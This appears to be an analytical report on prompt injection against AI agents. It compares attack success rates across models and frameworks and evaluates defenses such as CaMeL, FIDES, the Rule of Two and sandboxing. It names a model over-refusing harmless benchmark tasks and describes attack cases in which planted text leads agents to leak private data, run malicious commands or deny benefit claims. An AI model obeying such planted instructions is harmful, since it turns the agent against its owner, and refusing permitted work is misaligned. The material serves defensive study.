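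StruQ comes closest to copying the database fix of separating instructions from data. It gives the model the task and the data in separate parts and trains it to follow instructions only in the task part. A database enforces this separation in its code, whereas StruQ relies on the model having learned it. The attacks succeeded mostly by making text in the data part look like instructions from the system.

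These percentages are probably much higher than an ordinary attacker would achieve. Each is the result of a search for an attack that works, so 95% doesn't mean that 95 of every 100 hostile emails would get through. The researchers allowed the search a lot of computing power and, when attacking detectors, gave it the detector's confidence score after each try. They wanted to know whether a defense could be broken, not how much effort that would take. They also tested older models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3.

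On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human participants as a group succeeded every time. This comparison favors the participants because a success by any one of them counted. People also found successful attacks against every model in the Gray Swan competition that CAISI reported on, though they made a huge number of attempts.

Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as one layer of protection, because they are easy to add and block unsophisticated attacks. But combining several detectors didn't stop the adaptive attacks, and stricter settings would block more harmless text. The researchers are also doubtful about training a model on a fixed set of attacks. In earlier work on image recognition, training gave meaningful protection only when it generated new attacks against the model as it learned.

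### What recent system cards report

Models have improved greatly since that study. Their developers publish test results in system cards, which are reports on a new model's abilities and risks.

Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* covers Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. An automated attacker that adapted to the model had 100 attempts in each test environment. Anthropic reports that 8.0% of attacks succeeded against the model alone, 7.6% with the company's older safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones.

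The next table gives results for later Claude models. The figures for the first two models come from *Section 8*, an outside summary of Anthropic's April system card, and the rest come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In the computer-use tests, the model operates a computer for the user.

| Model | Test | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Computer use, one attempt | 17.8% |
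| Opus 4.6 | Browser, environments breached | 80.41% |
| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Computer use, one attempt | 0.43% |
| Mythos Preview | Browser, environments breached | 0.68% (1 of 148) |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark, 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 (July 2026) | Gray Swan benchmark, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | 0% |

The 1.4% for Opus 4.5 in a browser and the 80.41% for Opus 4.6 measure different things, so they don't show that Anthropic's browser agents became far less safe in a few months. The first is the share of individual attacks that succeeded with safeguards on, while the second is the share of environments in which at least one attack succeeded without them.

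The improvement between February and April is real, because the tests were the same. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, from the same set of notes, reports that attacks on Mythos Preview in another 19 scenarios almost never succeeded, even after 100 attempts. The Opus 5 result is also impressive, with no successful attacks in 129 scenarios. However, at the usual 95% confidence level, the true success rate could be as high as 2.3%, and a new kind of attack might succeed more often.

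Newer models aren't always more resistant. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on the Gray Swan benchmark, but that its scores on coding and computer-use tests fell between those of Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. In September, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an external benchmark for injections in outside material.

OpenAI's results also show a remaining weakness. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that the model resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect attacks, which come through outside content such as web pages and emails. The second figure implies that about one in 35 indirect attacks succeeded, and these attacks matter most for an agent that reads strangers' invoices.

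*FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, tests models on long business tasks, such as analyzing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. PromptArmor says this is the only known benchmark with any successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The company has an interest in finding weaknesses, but if its claim is right, the model resists the attacks in standard tests well, and those tests miss attacks that work. CAISI found the same problem with an older model, when tailored attacks did far better than published ones.

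### One attempt and many

A success rate per attempt understates the risk from an attacker who can keep trying. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each prompt injection attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Reducing the rate to 0.1% lowers that chance to about 10%, but making 1,000 attempts raises it to 63% again. If GPT-6 Sol's 2.87% failure rate applied to each attempt, 24 attempts would give the attacker about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

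Real attempts aren't independent, as CAISI's repeated tests also suggested. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. Eight independent attempts would have reached 79%. The formula therefore overstates the risk in situations that are hard to attack, although an attacker who learns from each failure can succeed more often than it predicts.

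An attacker can also try the same text on many agents. If 100,000 agents read a hostile web page and the attack has a 0.1% chance of working on each, the attacker can expect to hijack about 100, even if the outcomes aren't independent. Each owner would see at most one attempt.

David C recommends logging failed tool calls, because attackers usually have to refine an attack and their early failures may reveal them. This works only if they practice on the victim's system, and an attacker with private access to the same model and framework can practice on those first. IBM's testers warned that attackers could do this with the GitHub assistant.

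### How much depends on the framework

The same model may be easier to attack in one framework than another. Two studies have looked at this using AutoGen and CrewAI.

Nguyen and Husain built their mock university system in both AutoGen and CrewAI, with the same seven agents and the same tools. They ran 13 attacks on five models in each framework, 130 tests in all. The models refused 52.3% of the attacks in AutoGen but only 30.8% in CrewAI. Overall refusal rates varied less between models, from 38.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2 to 46.2% for Amazon's Nova Pro, a gap of only two tests out of 26. Grok 2 refused 2 of the 13 attacks in CrewAI, so it must have refused 8 in AutoGen.

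One possible explanation is that AutoGen passes the whole conversation to a specialist agent, while CrewAI's central agent gives each specialist a subtask. A specialist that sees only its subtask may not notice that the overall request is suspicious. The experiment wasn't designed to test this.

The study's results are also weaker evidence about prompt injection than they appear. Seven of the attacks asked the system to reveal details such as its instructions and tools, and only one was hidden in outside content. Another was an ordinary request for a student's record, included as a baseline. The researchers' conclusion that more than half of the malicious prompts succeeded is too strong, because models sometimes invented a result without carrying out the attack. The models are also old. The versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2 date from August, October and December 2024, and the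 newest model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is from 2025.

Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Red Teaming of Agentic AI*, conclude that the design of the system matters more than the choice of model. They tested four models from around 2025 (GPT-4.1 nano, Mistral Small, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Kimi K2). But their CrewAI system was a single restaurant receptionist agent, and their AutoGen system was a team of agents giving stock advice, so any difference could come from the framework, the number of agents, the tools or the subject. They also discarded attack scenarios that did not get a worrying response from a baseline model, so their headline figures, such as a 65% privacy risk for the multi-agent system, are scores on a deliberately hard test, not estimates of how often attacks succeed.

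Anthropic's browser tests are better evidence because they varied the safeguards on the same model. With Sonnet 4.5, the improved safeguards cut the attack success rate from 13.8% to 1.9%. Switching to the stronger Opus 4.5 without safeguards cut it only to 8.0%.

In later results, more of the protection came from the model itself. Safeguards only reduced the attack success rate against Opus 4.6 after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. Two months later, Mythos Preview resisted nearly all the browser attacks even without safeguards.

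All these figures measure whether an attacker can get the model to misbehave. The amount of harm that follows depends mostly on the tools, credentials and sandbox, which the framework and its owner control.

### Can people live with the remaining risk?

In August 2026, the research institute AI Now argued that the risk is too high for sensitive uses. Its researchers Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf tested agents built by Anthropic and OpenAI on a task that companies often advertise, checking untrusted code for security problems. Despite the agents' existing safeguards, an attacker could plant instructions in the material being checked and get the agent to run malicious commands on the user's machine.

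AI Now believes that nobody can fix this flaw in the model itself, and it advises against using agents in cyber defense, national security and critical infrastructure. It also recommends against any agent that reads untrusted data and can run arbitrary code or reach security-critical systems. Taken literally, this second recommendation would rule out a default installation of OpenClaw. AI Now doesn't consider human approval a sufficient safeguard either, because people who are busy or tired of prompts tend to approve every request.

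One demonstration doesn't show how often an attack would work. AI Now's claim that models "cannot distinguish between untrusted data and safe instructions" is also too strong, since recent models resist most injected instructions in tests. But AI Now's advice about critical infrastructure doesn't depend on that claim, because someone who wants to shut down a power grid can make thousands of attempts and needs only one to succeed.

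Anthropic called prompt injection "far from a solved problem" when it released Opus 4.5, and according to The Decoder, OpenAI admitted in December that it may never be fully solved. But Anthropic said it was aiming for agents that can handle valuable tasks "without significant prompt injection risk". On this view, developers should keep lowering attacks' success rate and adding safeguards until the remaining losses are tolerable.

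Companies already deal with phishing this way. They expect some employees to click on a bad link, so they filter email, require a second login step and limit what each account can do. The comparison is reasonable, but millions of agents may run the same model, so an attack that works on one is likely to work on many others. But a developer can also improve all of those agents by updating one model, which a company can't do with its employees.

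The developers' approach seems sensible for tasks such as filing invoices, where mistakes are minor and reversible, as long as the agent can do little else. It seems less so if the agent could also empty the mailbox, even when well under 1% of attacks succeed. David C passes on a simple rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. After opening the plumber's invoice, the agent could do only what the plumber is allowed to do, which doesn't include forwarding the owner's mail.

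## Trials of redesigned agents: what they prevent and what they cost

An agent that loses its privileges whenever it reads a stranger's text would be much harder to hijack, but it might be unable to finish its owner's task. Since 2025, several research groups have built similar agents and measured how many attacks still succeed and how many ordinary tasks the agents complete.

Most of these trials use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in a simulated office, Slack workspace, bank and travel service. Researchers plant hostile instructions in the emails, files and web pages the agent reads, then check whether it carries them out. The attacks are mostly fixed texts, so the results are weak evidence of how well the agents would resist attackers who adapt.

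### Writing the plan before reading the messages

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, divides the work between two language models. A privileged model writes a plan from the owner's request and the list of tools, without reading any outside text. A quarantined model, which has no tools, processes that text. An ordinary program, the interpreter, runs the plan and makes the tool calls.

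Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give a small example, in which the agent has to find Bob's email address in a channel's messages and tell him about a meeting. The privileged model writes the whole plan as a program before the agent reads anything. In simplified form, it looks like this:

```
messages = read_messages("general")
address = quarantined_model("Find Bob's address", messages)
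send_message(address, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

The interpreter runs the first line and stores the messages where the privileged model can't see them. The quarantined model then reads them and returns an address. If a message contains an instruction to forward the owner's mailbox, the instruction has no effect, because no line of the program forwards mail and the quarantined model can't add one.

An attacker could still post a false address for Bob. The interpreter therefore labels every value with its sources and the people who may read it, and any value computed from others inherits their labels. Before each tool call, a policy (a short piece of code) allows or denies the call based on the tool, its arguments and their labels. One policy in *CaMeLoT* forbids direct messages to a recipient who came from an untrusted source, so the interpreter would block the message to the false address.

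It would also refuse if the address were genuine, because the label records where the address came from, not whether it is correct. The owner would have to supply the address or keep it in a contact list the policy trusts. A looser policy could check only whether the message contains secrets, but then "Meeting at 3pm" might go to the attacker instead of Bob.

Planning ahead stops many attacks even without policies. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) examines all 144 combinations of task and attack in AgentDojo's banking suite. In 97 of them, the attack needed an action that a sensible plan for the task would never include. Policies matter for the other 47, such as a payment task in which the attacker changes the recipient.

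But the privileged model can write a plan that defeats CaMeL's protection. One banking task is to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With security policies switched off, the model twice wrote a program with a branch for every available tool, so whoever controlled the file could choose which tools the agent used.

### What planning ahead costs

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of other agents, but several later reruns found larger losses. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among small teams of agents and ran the teams with and without CaMeL in each agent. Dividing the tools hardly changed the difficulty of the tasks.

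| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Successful attacks without CaMeL | Successful attacks with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

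Fable 5 scored low partly because it often refused harmless tasks, perhaps because it recognized the benchmark as a prompt injection test. On the 45 tasks without refusals, it completed 91.1% without CaMeL and 84.4% with it.

CaMeL's drawbacks were smaller for the two strongest models than for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it added almost no protection on this test because those two models already resisted the attacks. CaMeL may still be worth using with them because its protection doesn't rely on the model recognizing an attack, so it should hold up better against attackers who adapt. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) offers a little evidence from newly generated attacks. CaMeL cut their success rate from 17.5% to 2.5%, but the agent completed only 27.5% of its tasks. A defense that used another model to clean incoming text let 7.5% of attacks succeed and kept task completion at 90%.

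Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any policies, and adding them further reduces the number of tasks it completes. When Garby and colleagues reran the bank tasks on two models, CaMeL completed 67% and 71% of them without policies but only 37.5% on each model with policies. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw itself, which lets the model choose one step at a time, completed 59. Both comparisons come from developers of rival designs, who may have had less practice getting good results from CaMeL.

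Peters-Gill and colleagues traced most of the failed tasks to plans that the model had written before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that finds an unexpected attachment can open it, but a CaMeL agent can open it only if the plan allowed for an attachment. In other cases, one agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for different dates, and the plan continued unchanged. Developers also have to describe the exact format of every tool's output, because the planner writes code for results it never sees.

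The problem gets worse when an agent operates a whole computer, because the plan has to cover whatever might appear on the screen. According to *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), plans for these tasks averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 tool calls and 4 branches on AgentDojo. CaMeL is also roughly 10 to 100 times slower than an unprotected agent, according to *AttriGuard* (2026), which measured an average of 165 seconds per task with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 105 seconds with Llama 3.3 70B.

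Two successors reduce some of these drawbacks. Before running a plan, CaMeLoT uses a program to search every path through it for rule violations. If the program finds one, the privileged model gets a description of that path and can try again, so the agent isn't refused halfway through a task. CaMeLoT can't check rules that depend on values known only later, and its simplified treatment of loops may reject some safe plans. *CapLite* (2026), a design for small models, completed as many tasks as CaMeL at less than a fifth of the cost. It stopped every attack, whereas CaMeL let through 20 of 13,935. But both completed only about 29% of tasks while under attack, and three less strict defenses completed 35 to 41% while letting through hundreds of attacks.

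### Gaps between agents and bugs in the interpreter

Protecting each agent separately doesn't protect a team of agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with three agents that each used CaMeL. The owner asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack, and the applicant database contained a hostile instruction. The database agent and the coordinator both treated the database's contents as untrusted. But the coordinator included the summary in the text of its request to the third agent, which sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as its user's instructions, and its planner added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

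The researchers fixed this by giving agents one channel for instructions and another for data. OpenClaw's provenance labels for messages between sessions have a similar purpose, but they only add a note advising the model. In the researchers' design, the receiving planner never sees the data. No attack succeeded after the change. It lowered scores on a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks by a further 3.2 percentage points on average, and the researchers call the extra loss modest. On the AgentDojo tasks, however, GPT-4.1 lost another 13 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro another 16.

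CaMeL's interpreter also has bugs. Garby and colleagues describe a program that changes a public value only if a secret number is low. CaMeL marks the value as secret only when the program changes it, so an unchanged value stays public even though it reveals that the number was high. In another case, placing untrusted text inside a longer text removed the untrusted label. The labels also didn't cover the code CaMeL used to retry failed programs. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal the rest.

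Developers can patch these bugs, and Peters-Gill and colleagues' version already avoids the last one because it doesn't retry. A redesigned agent still needs patches, but reviewers have much less code to check.

Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori on an interpreter with computer-checked proofs that labels follow the data. Its plans can explicitly mark a piece of untrusted data as acceptable, which leaves a record for reviewers. With its checks on, Randori completed about twice as many bank tasks as CaMeL with policies, and attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs.

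Both successful attacks involved the same task, which required the agent to read a file and make the payment described in it. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. A forged plumber's invoice would work the same way. The owner wants the agent to pay the invoice, and a label can show that the account number came from outside but not whether it belongs to the plumber.

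### Labels that follow the data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that keeps the usual loop, in which the model chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one. FIDES gives every piece of data two labels, one for whether the data is trustworthy and one for who may see it. The model's context takes the most restrictive combination of the labels of everything in it, and the framework checks these labels against a policy before each tool call.

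The second label can prevent a leak even when nobody is attacking. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to answer some email. One message is from Priya, with a preview of the quarterly sales, and another is from Marco, who isn't supposed to know the figures yet. The permitted readers are Alex and Priya for Priya's email, and Alex and Marco for Marco's. Only Alex may read both, so once the agent has read both emails, it needs a person's approval to send a reply to anyone else. If Priya had copied Marco in, the agent could reply to him without approval.

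With simple labels, one email from a stranger would make the whole context untrusted and block most of what the agent might do next. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted results in variables. The model sees only a variable's name, which it can use to pass the contents to another tool without reading them. When a task requires reading the contents, a quarantined model without tools can do so and put its answer in another variable.

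That doesn't help if the main model needs the answer to choose its next step. Suppose the agent should create a calendar event if any of three emails asks for a meeting. Costa and colleagues propose letting the quarantined model return only yes or no to the main model, since an attacker can't fit a new instruction into one word. The attacker could still cause a false yes and an unwanted meeting. A hostile email could also make the quarantined model produce an empty summary, and the agent would deliver it without breaking any rule.

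Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o, but without the restricted answers. In their tests, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES without policies. None succeeded against FIDES with policies, after the researchers had removed a few cases that the benchmark misjudged. They made the test easier by marking a kind of data as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, whereas real developers have no list of the kinds of data that attacks will use.

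| Share of ordinary tasks completed | No policy checks | Policy checks only | FIDES with policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Bank | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four settings, the unprotected agent completed 84% of tasks and FIDES completed 50%. With policy checks but no hidden variables, the agent completed 42%, so the variables recovered some of the lost performance. They reduced completion in the travel tasks, where the policies already allowed most of the tools and GPT-4o had trouble using the variables. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, raised FIDES's score on those tasks from 41% to 68%.

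A better model can't recover all the lost tasks, because the policy is meant to block some of them. The researchers count about 43% of the Slack tasks and 44% of the bank tasks as requiring the planner to see the data before choosing the next step, compared with 5% of the office tasks, so the right design depends on the job. AgentDojo may also understate the difficulty. On *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark with more changeable tasks, agents using GPT-4o completed far fewer tasks with defenses than without them.

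### Agents that do less

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) starts from the stricter principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. The paper argues that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models, so it recommends building agents for particular jobs.

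In the simplest pattern, the model turns a request into one of a fixed set of actions and never reads the result, so text in the result can't influence it. This would suit an agent that looks up order statuses, but not one that has to read an invoice. In another pattern, a separate model reads each document and returns only a restricted answer, such as whether the document is an invoice. A malicious document can then corrupt only the answer about itself. CaMeL combines two more of the patterns by writing its plan as code and keeping untrusted text away from the planner.

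These patterns are easiest to use when a developer knows in advance what the agent is for. OpenClaw's owners want an agent that can do whatever they think of next, which a fixed list of actions can't provide.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a quicker test for a design. It considers whether an agent can

- read untrustworthy material,
- reach sensitive systems or private data, and
- change something or communicate with the outside.

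Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these abilities unless a person supervises it or another reliable check is in place. An email agent normally has all three. The developer can let it read messages only from trusted senders, keep private data out of its reach, or require approval before it writes to anyone new. An agent's abilities can also change during a session. It could research a topic online, for example, and then permanently lose its outside connection before opening company files.

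The rule takes almost no effort to apply, but Meta reports no experiment on how well it works. It is meant to prevent the worst outcomes, and an agent that follows it can still give wrong answers because of something it read. Sessions are also less separate than the rule suggests if the agent has a long-term memory, because hostile text saved in one session can affect the next, as happened in Unit 42's attack on a Bedrock agent. Developers should therefore treat such a memory as untrustworthy material.

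When an agent needs all three abilities, the rule relies on human approval. Meta acknowledges that people may confirm a warning without reading it and that approval works poorly for background tasks.

### Limits outside the agent

Sandboxes and network limits apply regardless of the model's input. *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit* (Saboo and Dong, August 2026) presents a sample customer service agent that writes short programs to calculate refunds. Each program runs in a container with no network connection, very little memory and a five-second time limit. Ordinary containers share the host's kernel, the core of its operating system, so a flaw in the kernel could let a program escape. The sample therefore uses gVisor, which puts a second kernel between the program and the host.

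A malicious program in this sandbox could read any secrets inside it but couldn't send them out, because the sandbox has no network connection. The agent loses little from this restriction, since calculating a refund doesn't require the internet. A coding agent that has to download libraries needs some network access, and a list of permitted addresses protects it less than having no connection would. In a published attack on coding assistants, a hostile issue on GitHub led the agent to copy private code into a public comment. Any network rule that allowed the agent to use GitHub would also have allowed this attack.

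A sandbox also can't stop an agent from misusing access it is supposed to have. CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security, describes an agent that cancelled someone else's gym reservation. The agent had permission to use the booking service, and nothing limited it to its own user's reservations. To prevent this, the booking service has to check whose reservation the agent is changing.

The Google sample adds two controls. Each agent signs its changes to the database with its own key, so an auditor can detect if someone alters a refund afterwards. But an agent that an attacker has fooled will still sign a fraudulent refund. A separate gateway is supposed to block refunds larger than the order. The sample gateway searches the text of the database command for the expected amount, which is adequate for a demonstration. A real system should compare the refund and the order amount as numbers,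 because filters that match text have often failed elsewhere.

### Whether frameworks need rewriting

Hossain, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *The Containment Gap*, tested the effects of two small additions. They first checked LangChain, AutoGPT and the OpenAI Agents SDK for six kinds of protection and found that none of the three had any on by default. Developers could turn on four in LangChain, five in OpenAI's SDK and one in AutoGPT.

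The researchers then used LangChain to build a simulated government agent that decides benefit claims from an applicant's income and household size. They planted a note in its memory with a false policy of refusing low-income applicants from one region. The agent then wrongly refused every eligible applicant the note targeted, whether it ran on a small local model, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-4o. In a separate test, all 100 attempts to misuse the agent's tools succeeded.

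One of the additions checks everything the agent is about to save to memory. It rejects outside material in the wrong format and anything that matches certain patterns, such as wording that overrides a policy or denies benefits to a group. The other is a gate that every tool call must pass through. It allows only listed tools and works out the real location of each file before deciding whether the agent may use it. With both in place, these attacks no longer had any effect. The memory check added 0.016 milliseconds per call and the gate 0.129 milliseconds, and neither required changes to LangChain's own code.

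The gate's result should generalize fairly well, because the gate checks the tool's name and the file's real location, which an attacker can't change by rewording an instruction. It also works with any model, provided that every tool call goes through it. But it doesn't prevent misuse of a permitted tool, so it would not have saved the gym reservation.

The evidence for the memory check is much weaker. Its patterns cover the kind of note the researchers planted, but they acknowledge that other wording could get past it. They didn't test it against adaptive attackers, who have beaten far more sophisticated detectors. Their proof that one poisoned note can't cause lasting harm if the agent has both protections assumes that the check rejects every hostile note, which is difficult to achieve.

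In a harder version with five eligibility rules, GPT-4o-mini with the memory check on still changed one in six of the targeted decisions. These changes may have been ordinary inconsistency, because the region's rate of wrongful refusals was the same as before the attack.

A more dependable repair for this agent would be to have ordinary code make the decision instead of the model. The eligibility rule is fixed, so a few lines of code could apply it after the model extracts the income and household size from the claim. A false note in memory could not change that code. This repair would redesign the agent without changing the framework.

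*Stop Means Stop* (2026) provides further evidence that a complete rewrite isn't needed. It demonstrates repairs to the controls that stop an agent or hold an action for approval in six existing frameworks, although in one of them the repair didn't cover approvals. A hold blocks only actions, so other parts of the agent keep working while a person decides, and they may make plans based on information that the decision will make outdated.

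Borrowing one part of a redesign doesn't always work, however. *INFUSE* (2026) applied CaMeL's idea of setting a fixed policy before the agent reads anything, but only to shell commands, and without the interpreter or the quarantined model. Attacks succeeded about as often as before. The paper limits this finding to its own adaptation. The result is unsurprising, though, because much of CaMeL's protection comes from keeping untrusted text away from the planner, which this version didn't do.

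### Redesigns in mainstream frameworks

Microsoft has gone furthest in adding such a design to an existing framework. In May 2026, it released FIDES as an experimental part of Agent Framework, according to its *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026). Developers can turn it on for an existing agent without replacing the agent's loop. They label data sources and state which tools may run after the agent has read untrusted or private data.

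Microsoft's example is an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. A hostile report contains instructions to read a file of secrets and post the contents as a public comment. The model may follow them and read the file, but the file's label makes the whole context private, so the framework blocks the comment or asks a person to approve it. By default, FIDES also hides the report from the main model, which requires a second model call whenever the agent needs to read it.

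GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, has a similar feature behind an experimental setting. GitHub's MCP server can label material from public repositories as untrusted and material from private ones as trusted and private. This is convenient, but the server would also label a stranger's text as trusted if an employee had pasted it into a private repository. So far, the feature covers only some of the GitHub server's tools and no other MCP servers.

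Extending it takes a lot of work. Microsoft has published a gateway that can add labels to other MCP servers, but for each tool someone has to describe the output, write a function that assigns labels, and write or choose a policy. It would be quicker for the gateway to rely on the hints that MCP servers provide, such as whether a tool only reads data. But developers would then have to trust the servers' own descriptions, and Ananto and colleagues found many servers whose code didn't match their descriptions.

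Google has taken a smaller step, because its refund agent is a sample application. The sandbox, signatures and gateway protect other agents built with the Agent Development Kit only if their developers copy them.

Microsoft's version of FIDES also has an unsafe default, which treats a tool's output as trusted and public if the developer forgets to label the tool. OpenClaw's hand-written list of protected settings failed in the same way when new settings appeared. Microsoft is asking developers whether unlabeled tools should count as untrusted instead. That would be safer, but one forgotten label could then make the rest of a session untrusted, and the owner would get more approval requests.
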